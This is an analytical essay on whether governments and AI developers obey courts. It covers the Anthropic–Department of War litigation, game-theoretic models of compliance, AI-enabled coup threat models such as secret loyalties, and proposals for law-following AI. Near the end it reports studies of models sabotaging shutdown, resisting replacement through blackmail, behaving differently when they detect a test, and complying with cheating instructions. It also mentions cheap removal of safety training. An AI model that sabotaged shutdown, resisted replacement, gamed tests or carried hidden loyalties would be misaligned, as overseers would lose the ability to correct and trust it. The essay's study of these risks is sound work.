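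Truman's obedience shows that a wartime president may accept a serious setback to comply with a ruling. But Lincoln believed the country's survival was at stake, while Truman had less to fear. A president who thought pausing an AI project would let a rival state dominate the world might see the choice more as Lincoln did.

President Nixon had more to lose personally. In July 1974 the Supreme Court unanimously ordered him to hand over White House recordings for the trial of his former aides. One recording showed that he had tried to use the CIA to obstruct the FBI's investigation of the Watergate break-in. He complied, and resigned 16 days after the ruling. This is the strongest of these examples of obedience, though Nixon would almost certainly have faced impeachment if he had refused.

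### The record since January 2025

Famous cases can't show how often a government disobeys court orders. *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Thanawala, 2026) reported an Associated Press review of the second Trump administration's first 15 months. District judges found that the administration had violated their orders in at least 31 lawsuits over policy, about one in eight of those in which courts had blocked its actions. Legal scholars and former judges could recall at most a few violations over a full term of other recent presidents.

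Officials usually argued about what an order meant instead of openly refusing to obey it. For example, a judge barred the Department of Homeland Security from making disaster aid depend on states' cooperation with immigration enforcement. The department kept the condition on some grants but said the condition would apply only if a higher court overrode the judge.

An earlier Washington Post count produced a higher rate. Newser's *Administration Ignores Rulings in 1 of 3 Cases, Analysis Shows* (2025) reports that the Post found accusations that the administration defied or frustrated court oversight in 57 of 165 cases with rulings against it. Accusations are weaker evidence than the judges' findings that the Associated Press counted.

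The largest count covers habeas cases, in which detained immigrants challenge their detention. *1,444 Cases* (Pompilio, 2026) reports many cases since January 2025 in which the government failed to comply with a court order, up from 300 in a list published in April. According to Pompilio's *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases*, the researchers drew on press coverage and lists compiled by judges, and used Anthropic's Claude to write programs that searched court dockets. A person then confirmed that a judge had found a violation in each case.

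The total of 1,444 doesn't distinguish serious violations from trivial ones. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project reports that the overwhelming majority of noncompliance in these cases was failure to file documents on time. The total is also small relative to the number of cases. *Tracking the Historic Rise of Habeas Cases Filed by Detained Immigrants* (Talbot, Rebala and Astudillo, 2026) counted 100,793 by December 1, and 1,444 is about 1.4% of that.

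The true rate of violations is probably higher, because researchers can count only the ones they find. When a New Jersey judge made the government review its own compliance, the government identified 52 violations across 547 cases, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The violations included a deportation that a court had forbidden. Reason (2026) puts the number of violated orders in New Jersey at 72.

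The White House says it will "continue to comply with lawful court rulings" and that higher courts have overturned unlawful ones. Will Chamberlain of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, told Thanawala that officials are "generally complying, appealing and winning". Higher courts sided at least partly with the administration in 15 of the 31 policy lawsuits. But the law generally requires a party to obey even a mistaken order until a court pauses or reverses it.

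Pressure from judges has had some effect. Officials eventually backed down in about a third of the 31 lawsuits. In New Jersey, a senior Justice Department official thanked the judge for the chance to explain and promised full compliance, according to Above the Law (2026). Minnesota's chief federal judge has called senior officials to testify and published a list of violated orders. Just Security describes both as powerful ways to hold the administration accountable.

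The Supreme Court has narrowed the orders that judges can issue against the government. In *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), it held 6–3 that federal judges probably lack authority to issue universal injunctions, which protect people who aren't part of the lawsuit. If ten people proved that an AI surveillance program was illegal, the government might only have to stop watching those ten. Plaintiffs can still seek wider protection through a class action, and the Court left open whether judges can strike down an agency's rule for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act. Both routes take more work, and the government can dispute how far each ruling extends.

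### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

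Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth issued his formal designation of the company on March 3. He relied on two procurement statutes. Challenges under one of them go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

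| Date in 2026 | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | Anthropic sues | Anthropic sues |
| March 26 | Judge Rita Lin blocks the president's directive, Hegseth's ban and the designation | |
| April 8 | | Judges refuse to pause the second designation but speed up the case |
| August 27 | Lin rules for Anthropic on most claims | |
| September 25 | | Judges uphold the second designation, 2–1 |
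| October 13 | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed with Anthropic that the government had punished it for its speech, given it no chance to respond beforehand and exceeded its statutory powers. The statute she considered concerns the risk of an "adversary" sabotaging military systems. She noted that the government's whole rationale was a four-page memo, which complained about Anthropic's hostility in the press. The day after the formal designation, the memo's author emailed the company that a deal was "very close". Lin rejected a separate claim that the president had no power at all to issue his directive, and ruled for agencies that had done nothing or taken only interim steps.

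The D.C. Circuit took the security argument much more seriously. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorized tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin had found that Anthropic can't access or alter a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. That finding doesn't rule out tampering before delivery, but the Pentagon also tests each new model before using it.

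Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. But the Pentagon could have dealt with that uncertainty by changing suppliers. According to the law blog Notice & Comment, the Pentagon used a rarely invoked statute instead of ending the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

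Agencies began complying with the president's directive within hours, and they later complied with Lin's injunction too. The government appealed but didn't ask for an emergency pause, and in August Lin wrote that it had been obeying the injunction for more than five months. This is real evidence of obedience by an administration that was fighting many other judges. But the injunction was fairly easy to obey, because it didn't require the Pentagon to use Claude and the D.C. Circuit had left the second designation in force.

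The lawsuits also narrowed Hegseth's ban. His original announcement barred contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers later told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department.

The Pentagon can still remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defense work. The D.C. Circuit case was ongoing in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment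 for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

The dispute shows that a court can quickly protect an AI developer from government punishment. Lin issued her injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued, when the company still stood to lose billions of dollars in revenue that year. But protecting a developer doesn't necessarily limit what the government does with AI, since even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon could buy a model from a company with fewer restrictions. Neither court decided whether the government could force a developer to supply a model on the government's terms, because Hegseth didn't carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act.

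### Courts under party control

In China, a judge is unlikely to issue an order that the leadership would want to disobey. Communist Party committees supervise the courts, prosecutors and police. The constitution bars administrative bodies, organizations and individuals from interfering with judges, but that ban doesn't mention the party. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, then China's chief judge, told other judges to resist the Western idea of judicial independence.

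Chinese citizens sue government agencies and sometimes win. If an agency ignores a judgment, the court can fine the responsible official 50 to 100 yuan (about $7 to $14) a day, and can detain officials in serious cases. These suits can help the central government discipline local officials. But plaintiffs can't use them to challenge decisions about national defense, and the law that allows them doesn't cover the party's leadership.

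Chinese courts have stronger tools against private defendants than against the government. They can put people who refuse to obey a judgment on a national blacklist that bars them from flights and high-speed trains. If a Chinese AI company defied a court, the government would therefore back the court. But if the party leadership itself held a decisive AI advantage, no Chinese court could be expected to restrain it.

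A government can also move from disobeying its courts to controlling them. In March 2016 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down a law that would have hampered the tribunal's work. The government refused to publish the judgment, a step required for it to take effect. By the end of that year the governing party had installed an ally as the tribunal's president. Judges chosen by the government then increasingly decided the cases, so the government had much less reason to ignore the tribunal.

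## Why powerful actors obey the law, and what advanced AI changes

President Truman commanded an army, yet he returned the steel mills on the day the Supreme Court ruled against him. In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson (2011) borrows another scholar's words to ask why "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels". Constitutional lawyers often answer that courts enforce the constitution. Levinson objects that this leaves the question open, because a president still needs some reason to obey a court.

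Scholars have suggested that powerful actors may obey the law because they fear punishment, want to keep a good reputation, expect many people to resist together if a court rules against them, or believe that the law deserves obedience. Advanced AI could weaken all of these motives, but some much sooner than others.

### Fear of punishment

A company that breaks the law has to fear the stronger power of the state, but nobody within a country is stronger than its government. The threat of punishment therefore has to work on the people who carry out the government's orders. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, point out that soldiers and police may face punishment once the ruler who gave them illegal orders has lost power. Greece prosecuted members of its military and police within two years of its return to democracy in 1974, while courts in Chile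 and Argentina began convicting hundreds of officials more than twenty years after their dictatorships ended.

An official who thinks this could happen may stall when given an illegal order. The ruler may then do better with a lawful policy that officials carry out well than with an illegal one that they carry out badly.

### Reputation and repeated dealings

A king who borrows money could keep it, but then he might never get another loan. Suppose defaulting would save him £50 million and access to credit is worth £5 million a year. If he discounts the future at 5% a year, future credit is worth £100 million today, so he repays. If a war threatens his throne and he discounts the future at 20%, that credit is worth only £25 million, so he defaults.

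*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes a long history of rulers breaking agreements under the strain of major wars or when they found a more plentiful source of money. Edward I of England, for example, seized the wealth of the country's Jews once Italian merchants began operating on a larger scale.

The English Crown gained from a limit on its own power after the revolution of 1688. It began to need Parliament's consent to change its agreements, which made it a more trustworthy borrower, because Parliament represented wealthy people, including those the Crown wanted to borrow from. In the early 1600s the Crown had often forced people to lend. It borrowed about £112,000 in 1604–5, nominally for a year, and still owed about £20,000 of it in December 1609. Between 1688 and 1697, government borrowing grew more than tenfold.

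AI developers that need outside capital have a similar reason to keep their promises. But a developer whose models earned enough to pay for all its chips would, like Edward, have a new source of money and less need of the old one. A developer or government that believed it was in a race for survival would also give little weight to the future. Both conditions in which kings broke their promises are therefore likely in a close race for a decisive lead.

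Winning the AI race could make reputation matter even less. States can hold one another to their promises because they expect to deal with each other again, but Patell and Guest suggest that a state with a decisive advantage might no longer care how others treat it. It would still lose something by ruling as a tyrant instead of being admired for its prosperity, but they doubt this loss would be enough to make its promises credible.

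### Courts as a signal

People who would resist a lawless government face a coordination problem, because a few people resisting alone will probably fail. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, models the defense of rights as a coordination problem. He argues that a democracy is stable only if officials find it in their own interest to respect its limits on their behavior.

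Levinson discusses a theory in which a court works as a "fire alarm", telling the public that the government has exceeded its legal limits. A ruling can help people act together because everyone hears it at once and knows that others have heard it too. This works best when a government acts against most of its people. If a majority wants to mistreat a minority, the ruling may not move anyone to act.

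### Insurance and legitimacy

Political parties may also support courts as insurance. A party that expects to lose some elections gains from judges who will restrain its opponents later, so it tolerates rulings against itself now. Levinson notes that this motive fades when a party feels secure, and suggests that this may explain why the dominant Republicans after the Civil War and Democrats in the 1930s attacked the Supreme Court. A party that expected AI to keep it in power indefinitely would lose this reason to tolerate rulings against itself.

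The law professor Josh Chafetz, replying to Levinson, argues that some people obey the constitution because they feel morally obliged to. Levinson accepts that perceptions of fairness affect support for the Supreme Court, but thinks much of that support depends on whether people like its decisions. The Court's major rulings have mostly imposed a national consensus on a few states or cities, so national leaders have rarely had to give up much. But the failure of President Franklin Roosevelt's 1937 plan to add friendly justices is some evidence of a deeper commitment, because he was extremely popular and the Court was blocking his program.

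### A worked example

Suppose a ruler would gain 60 by defying a court order if ten groups of staff, officials and suppliers all helped, and 10 less for each group that refused. These numbers are invented, and real groups would differ in importance. The ruler would break even if six groups refused and lose 10 if seven did, so a ruler who expects seven refusals will obey.

Now suppose AI can do the work of five groups. The other five can impose a loss of at most 50, so the ruler comes out 10 ahead even if all of them refuse. The court's order is still valid, but the people willing to support it no longer have enough power to enforce it.

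Deterrence could fail well before that point, because each group has to guess what the others will do. Suppose a group that refuses to help the ruler loses 8 in jobs or contracts if the ruler succeeds, and gains 4 in public esteem if at least seven groups refuse and the ruler backs down. A group that helps gains and loses nothing. Refusing is then worthwhile only if the group thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that enough others will refuse.

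Before the court rules, each group might put the chance that any other group will refuse at 60%. If the groups decide independently, the chance that at least six of the other nine refuse is 48%, so nobody refuses. If the ruling raises each group's estimate from 60% to 90%, the chance that enough others refuse rises to 99%, and everybody refuses, even though the court has no force of its own.

The table shows what happens after the ruling as AI replaces more groups.

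| Groups AI replaces | Groups left | Most they can cost the ruler | Groups the ruler must win over to profit | Chance that enough others refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 5 | 99% |
| 2 | 8 | 80 | 3 | 85% |
| 3 | 7 | 70 | 2 | 53% |
| 4 | 6 | 60 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 0 | 0% |

If AI replaced three groups, the remaining seven could still deter the ruler, but only if all seven refused to help. Each group would see a 53% chance that the other six would refuse, which is too low, so all seven would help. In this example, the law stops constraining the ruler after AI replaces three groups, not five.

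Dragu and Polborn reach a similar result in a more formal model. In their numerical example, officials put an effort of 2 into a legal policy. They put about 1.9 into an illegal policy if they expect one another to work hard, and about 0.6 if they expect one another to hold back. The penalties are the same in both cases, but a ruler with weak support is more likely to fall and leave officials exposed to punishment. When officials hold back, the ruler will obey a law that falls up to 1.4 short of the ruler's preferred policy. When they work hard, the ruler will accept a gap of only 0.1. Most of the law's constraint on the ruler in this example therefore comes from what officials expect of each other.

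An AI system has no career or pension to lose and can't go to prison. If AI did all the work of carrying out policies, and developers hadn't trained it to refuse illegal orders, it would put full effort into illegal policies as well as legal ones. In Dragu and Polborn's model, the ruler would then have no reason to obey any law that prohibited their preferred policy.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

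Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. In the past, anyone attempting a coup has needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running. The three researchers describe three main ways that AI could remove this need:

- Heads of government or military commanders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
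- The leaders of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties, which pass their tests and then go into use across the government or the armed forces.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to gain an overwhelming advantage in strategy, persuasion, cyber operations and weapons.

In the worked example, replacing staff with AI leaves fewer groups that can refuse to cooperate. Secret loyalties are harder to notice, because the court and the public would still count ten independent groups when several would side with the ruler. Exclusive access could reduce the harm each group can do. If better planning and quick substitutes cut the loss per refusal from 10 to 5, all ten groups could impose a loss of only 50, and the ruler would gain more than it lost by defying the court, even if AI had not fully replaced anyone.

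How soon this could happen depends on when machines can do both office work and physical work. Software may be able to run a tax office, but a ruler who has lost the support of the police would also need machines that can guard buildings and make arrests.

### What could still restrain the actor

AI projects depend on chips, electricity and land. Barnett and Scher think other countries can probably detect and sabotage a project as long as training needs so many chips. A data center that can't buy new chips can keep using its old ones for years, but without electricity it stops almost immediately unless it has its own supply. These needs restrain a company more than a government, which already controls its own land and can usually secure power for its projects. A government would worry mainly about foreign chip factories and rival states.

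Rivals with similar AI would be a stronger check. If Congress, the states and competing developers all had comparable systems, they could look for secret loyalties and defend their own networks. A lead that seemed temporary would also give its holder a reason to behave well, since others might later be able to retaliate. But it could also lead an ambitious leader to act before the lead disappeared.

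A plot inside the project needs people to train the model, alter its loyalties and hide the change from colleagues, and any of them could expose the plot to a reporter or a judge. As AI does more of the research, fewer people need to know about it. The plotters would also have to trust their AI. A system able to take over a country for someone might keep the power for itself, and plotters who had replaced the human staff would have removed the people best placed to stop the system. This risk should worry careful plotters but won't deter those who are confident in the system's loyalty.

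Some leaders would obey the law even if they could safely ignore it, but it is hard to know which ones. Patell and Guest describe a "type shift" problem, in which an actor's intentions can change because different people take over or because power changes the people already there. An aggressive actor also has good reason to show restraint until it is strong enough to act without it. A developer's good record while it depends on banks, staff and the police is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave if it no longer needed them.

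AI could strengthen enforcers too. Investigators could use it to search a company's records within hours or trace hidden chips, which would help reduce the delays that have weakened many lawsuits. But enforcers would probably rent these systems from the same few developers, and Kolt has warned that developers could steer enforcement to suit themselves. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

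Together, these checks make a sudden seizure of power look unlikely while several developers have similar AI capabilities and still depend on large human workforces. But if one developer pulled far ahead, the checks could all weaken at once, because it would have weaker rivals, less need for investors and fewer employees who could object.

### When law stops binding

A company that merely dominates its market can look for loopholes, but it gains nothing by openly defying a final order that the state is willing to enforce.

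A government is less willing to punish a company it can't do without. Suppose it would lose 80 in disrupted services by punishing the company. It won't enforce an order worth 50 to it, and a company that knows this can ignore the order. But the government would still act to prevent a loss of 200, such as from an attempt to seize power. An indispensable company would therefore escape the law on smaller matters first, perhaps including safety tests whose benefits seem uncertain. A second supplier could restore much of the law's force by reducing what the government would lose by punishing the first.

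A company that could defeat the police and the army would have nothing to fear from a domestic court. Its own values might still restrain it, and so might foreign states or people whose help it needed. It would obey the law only as far as one of these gave it a reason to.

Governments, which command the enforcers, have always been closer to this position. Their obedience has depended on staff who might refuse orders, voters and rivals who might punish them, and leaders who believed in the law. AI that replaces human staff therefore threatens legal limits on governments more directly than limits on companies. A president would only have to replace the people who could refuse, while a company would first have to overpower the state or win it over.

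It may be hard to tell when this has happened, because an actor that wants to do what the law requires looks the same as one that has no choice. Minor violations could be an early sign. Dragu and Polborn describe a case in which officials tolerate small breaches but withhold effort when the breach is large. In their example, the legal limit is 1.8 and the ruler's ideal policy is 3, but the ruler does best by choosing 2, a slight violation. If AI replaced some of those officials, the ruler could exceed the limit by more.

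### Ruling through law after capturing the lawmakers

An actor that controls the lawmakers can have the law changed, so it doesn't need to defy anyone. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that a sovereign can't be subject to its own law, because it can repeal any law that troubles it: "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound."

Changing the law can also be much easier than breaking it. In Dragu and Polborn's model, officials work at full effort on a legal policy because they expect no punishment for it. The model assumes that rulers can't simply change what is legal, since it treats human rights as limits on ordinary legislation. If a ruler could legalize an order, officials who would have resisted it as illegal would carry it out willingly. In the worked example, the court would have no violation to announce, so none of the ten groups would get a signal to refuse.

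In March 1933, Germany's parliament voted 444 to 94 for the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws by itself, including laws that departed from the constitution. The government had kept the Communist members out, and Nazi paramilitaries stood in the chamber. But because the vote met the required two-thirds majority, officials and judges could tell themselves that they were following the law.

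The US Constitution is hard to amend because 38 states must approve any change. But Congress sets the number of Supreme Court justices by ordinary statute. An actor that controlled the presidency and Congress could add friendly justices, who could reinterpret the Constitution without an amendment. A company could seek the same result through politicians who depended on its money or its AI.

Voters may sincerely want faster AI progress, so a law that favors an AI developer isn't always a sign of capture. Such a law is more worrying if legislators couldn't safely have refused it, or if voters can't reverse it later. North and Weingast observe that a rule works very differently when the ruler can easily revise it. The 1688 settlement made the Crown's promises credible because Parliament could refuse the Crown and had its own reasons to do so. Parliament's consent would not have constrained the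 Crown if one actor had controlled both.

The new laws might still lack moral authority. Levinson (2024), in *Law for Leviathan*, compares constitutional law with international law because both try to make the state a subject of law and not just its source. *Exorcising Hobbes's Ghost* (2025), a review of the book, argues that Levinson treats law as a means of control and so confuses its authority with coercion. That distinction would matter after a capture, because citizens and officials could regard a statute as validly passed and still think they had no duty to obey it.

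Relying on the law of their day doesn't always protect officials from later punishment. After German reunification in 1990, courts convicted East German border guards who had shot people trying to escape, despite the guards' defense that East German law had allowed it. Officials who serve a captured legal system might fear similar trials. But the guards faced trial only because their state had collapsed, and officials would have little to fear from a future court if AI made their ruler's hold on power look permanent.

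## Building AI systems that refuse illegal orders

When AI replaces soldiers and civil servants, it removes people who might have refused an illegal order. Developers could restore some of that check by training AI systems to refuse too. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes making this a legal requirement, especially for AI that exercises government power. A law-following AI would be loyal to its owner or commander, but only within the law. It would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones.

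"Law-Following AI" contrasts AI that obeys the law with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that benefits the person it works for. A henchman might obey the law most of the time, just as a drug smuggler obeys traffic laws to avoid attention. But it has a reason to obey only when a violation might hurt its boss. It also wouldn't testify against its boss in exchange for a lighter sentence, and the boss could erase its memory.

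Lawsuits might not make up for an AI agent's lack of a human conscience. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who fakes a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will usually pay. If the warden were an AI, the prisoner couldn't sue it, because it isn't a legal person, and couldn't sue the state either if the state had strong sovereign immunity. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports that few participants disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials.

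Law-following AI could be a stronger check than human staff in one respect. People often hesitate to refuse an order because they don't know whether enough others will join them, whereas a system trained to refuse wouldn't need that assurance. But copies of the same model would probably all respond the same way, so a single mistake or change in training could remove the whole check.

### Which laws count and how the system interprets them

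O'Keefe and colleagues care most about AI obeying constitutional law, basic injury law and the central parts of criminal law. They care much less about offenses like jaywalking, and don't want AI to obey every law perfectly. Many crimes require intent, which is hard to establish in a machine. Kolt describes a way around this, in which an AI agent avoids any conduct that would be illegal if a person did it.

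The system also needs a way to decide what the law requires. If it relied on its own reading of statutes, it might reach conclusions that no court would accept and act on them in thousands of offices at once. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the system to predict how a court would rule. The prediction would have to ignore the chance of bribing a judge, hiding evidence or getting a pardon, because none of those makes an act legal. This approach would help little with the many rules for the executive branch that are unlikely ever to come before a court.

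Refusing an order is different from reporting it. An AI that reported crimes could reveal secret programs to overseers, but it could also accuse innocent people based on forged evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI currently tell their models not to act as unauthorized whistleblowers. As a compromise, the system could record each refusal in a log that an inspector general could read and the official who gave the order couldn't delete.

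### An order to ignore an injunction

Suppose again that a judge has ordered the Pentagon to stop testing the AI agent that injured Keller, the hypothetical hospital patient. This time, other AI systems run the tests, and the secretary of defense tells them to continue.

If those systems were henchmen, they would take the injunction into account only if continuing the tests might get the secretary into trouble. They might even hide the tests from the secretary so that the secretary could truthfully deny knowing about them. A law-following system would confirm that the injunction was genuine, stop the tests and explain why. The secretary might then dispute the injunction.

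| The secretary's argument | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| A higher court has paused the order | Check the higher court's records, and resume if they confirm the pause |
| The order covers only an older version of the agent | Read the order, and if it is unclear, stay stopped while lawyers ask the judge |
| The judge got the law wrong | Stay stopped, because a mistaken order generally binds until a court pauses or reverses it |
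| The president has declared the order invalid | Unsettled, because a president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch |

O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require AI to reject a president's interpretation of the law. They also worry about giving judges too much power, since a single district judge might be able to change how every law-following system in the country behaves. They suggest that a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country should hear such disputes first.

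Suppose it is unclear whether the order covers the new version of the agent. If stopping a lawful test does 1 unit of harm and continuing a forbidden one does 10, the system should stop whenever the chance that the order applies is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the system ran missile defenses, stopping them by mistake might do 20 units of harm. With the harm of wrongly continuing still at 10, it should then stop only if the chance were above 20 in 30, or about 67%. These numbers are invented, but whoever set the real ones would largely determine how often the system obeyed courts, so legislators have good reason to set them instead of leaving them to the Pentagon.

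The secretary could also withhold the injunction from the system, which would be easy on a classified network with no access to court records, or divide the work among several systems so that none had enough information to identify it as illegal. Courts could help by sending electronically signed orders directly to the systems concerned. The signatures would also make it harder for an enemy to forge an order that switched off a country's defenses.

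If the systems still refused, the secretary would need people to run the tests or replace the model, and those people could refuse or tell the judge.

### How current models behave

Today's models are good enough at legal reasoning to make the proposal plausible, although they may not obey the law. According to Lawfare's proceedings, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a leading test of legal reasoning. OpenAI's o3 model earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025.

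In experiments that Nils Köbis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, people and language models acted as assistants, and some of their instructions were to misreport die rolls or taxable income for someone else's profit. When told to cheat as much as possible, people complied less than half the time, while the models usually complied. Specific prohibitions reduced the models' cheating but usually didn't eliminate it. The experiments involved laboratory games rather than crimes, but they suggest that replacing human staff with those models would have removed many refusals.

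Models also break rules that get in the way of a task. In 2025, Palisade Research, a safety group, gave models a series of math problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100. A 7% failure rate would be far too high for an AI system under a court order to stop.

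In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic put models in charge of email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. In a variation, it did so in 55% of runs where its output described the situation as real, but in only 6.5% of runs where its output described the situation as a test. The scenario left the model few other options, and newer models may behave better. But the difference supports Kolt's concern that models often detect tests and behave differently in them, so a good test score may overstate how lawfully they will act in use.

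Kolt reports that researchers have built tests for insider trading, deceptive marketing and copyright violations by AI agents. In some cases, telling an agent to comply with the relevant law improves its behavior. This is easy to do, but it depends on an owner who wants the agent to obey the law. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that the absence of illegal orders isn't enough to prevent illegal acts either, since OpenAI hadn't told its models to break into that company.

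### Developers' rules on seizing power

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the document the company uses to shape the model's values, says Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself." *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay on the California Law Review's website, quotes the constitution's comparison of Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process or through fraud and coercion, and whether courts, elections and the press can still hold that person to account.

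The constitution also contains a few "hard constraints" that Claude must never violate. One forbids it to help with an extreme and illegitimate seizure of power, but none requires it to obey the law in general. Dario Amodei has suggested that every model's constitution could be required to begin with a "special section that takes precedence", and Kolt proposes that the law could fill that section.

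Claude's constitution has gaps. It covers Anthropic's general-access models, but the company also trains specialized models that don't fully fit it, so a government customer might get a model with different rules. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* finds it extremely unclear what Claude may do when the people controlling it are illegitimate, such as a mercenary group that has stolen the model.

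OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) begins with "red-line principles" that put human safety and human rights first. They rule out using the models to conduct mass surveillance or erode participation in civic life. OpenAI has also narrowed its rule on illegal conduct. Mowshowitz recounts in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that an earlier version required models not to "promote, facilitate or engage" in illegal activity, while the February 2025 version required them not to actively break the law themselves. A model could follow the newer rule and still advise someone planning a crime, unless another rule prevented it.

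### Duties for developers and government buyers

Companies can change these documents whenever they like, so O'Keefe and colleagues want legal duties as well. Legislators could impose them on anyone who develops, possesses, deploys or uses an AI agent. A developer might have to take reasonable care to ensure its agents follow the law, and pay for the resulting harm if it didn't.

Under one proposal, a government agency would have to show that an AI agent reached a minimum score for obeying the law before the agent could run a prison or take part in military operations. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that the agent must obey the law even when someone instructs it not to. Private developers might only have to publish which laws their agents follow and how reliably, because a full licensing system could slow innovation and restrict personal freedom.

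Courts could also cancel a henchman's actions, for example by striking down a regulation it had issued. Chip makers could build processors that run only certified agents, and Congress could require federal agencies to use those processors. This would make it harder for an official to switch to a henchman.

Governments may resist, because a system that refuses orders can look like a way for its developer to keep control. The Pentagon feared this about Anthropic and Claude. A law-following system would partly address that fear, since it would carry out all the "lawful uses" that the Pentagon demanded, including some that Anthropic forbids. But mistakes could be deadly. In an example from the workshop proceedings, an autonomous weapon wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target and endangers allied soldiers.

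A government could avoid the problem by keeping AI out of sensitive jobs. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that this would last, because AI could greatly improve public services and foreign rivals might adopt it anyway.

### Retraining the system or changing the law

Whoever controls a model can usually retrain it, sometimes cheaply. In 2023, researchers with access to the weights of Meta's Llama 2 undid its safety training for less than $200. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz thinks it is too early to make Claude's constitution hard to amend, because Anthropic will need to correct it. An essay in Lawfare objects to calling the document a constitution, since a real one protects the people by limiting the ruler's power and Anthropic's isn't meant to do that.

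A legal duty to build AI systems that refuse illegal orders would make it harder to hide retraining them to obey. If a changed model lost its certification, an agency that wanted an obedient one would have to find engineers willing to build it, then either pass a new test or run the model illegally. That wouldn't stop a leader who had loyal engineers and no fear of courts. It would help in the more common case where an official wants to break the law but needs the cooperation of people who don't.

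The controller could also change the law. A system that obeyed whatever the legislature passed would have carried out the laws that Hitler's cabinet made under the Enabling Act. Anthropic tries to prevent this by telling Claude that its support for checks and balances needn't depend on the law requiring them. But voters may reasonably dislike a private company putting its idea of legitimacy above a statute. OpenAI warns in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of the social good, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level."

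O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to a company's values as a guide for AI systems because elected representatives make law and courts can settle disputes about it. Their approach seems better for ordinary cases, but a short list of fixed refusals, such as never helping to cancel an election, could cover the rare case in which someone has captured the legislature. Voters would have less reason to distrust the list if legislators wrote it while power was still widely shared.

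### Unjust laws and laws written by AI

The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 made it a crime to help people escape from slavery. A law-following AI would have refused to help them, and a government could have used it to hunt them down. Human officers sometimes choose not to enforce a cruel law. If law-following AI replaced them, it would refuse illegal orders but not cruel legal ones.

AI could also make unjust laws harder to resist by enforcing them too well. Kolt warns that "perfect enforcement", in which AI finds and punishes every violation, could end civil disobedience. AI might also punish people before they could challenge a law in court. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop, which is one reason they don't demand perfect compliance. Legislators could require AI to refuse illegal acts without letting agencies use it to detect every offense.

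AI systems that obey existing law may also cause serious harm, because legislators wrote the law for people. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) gives the example of large numbers of AI agents that learn to get around rules against manipulating financial markets. Each of the agents' actions might be harmless if a person did it.

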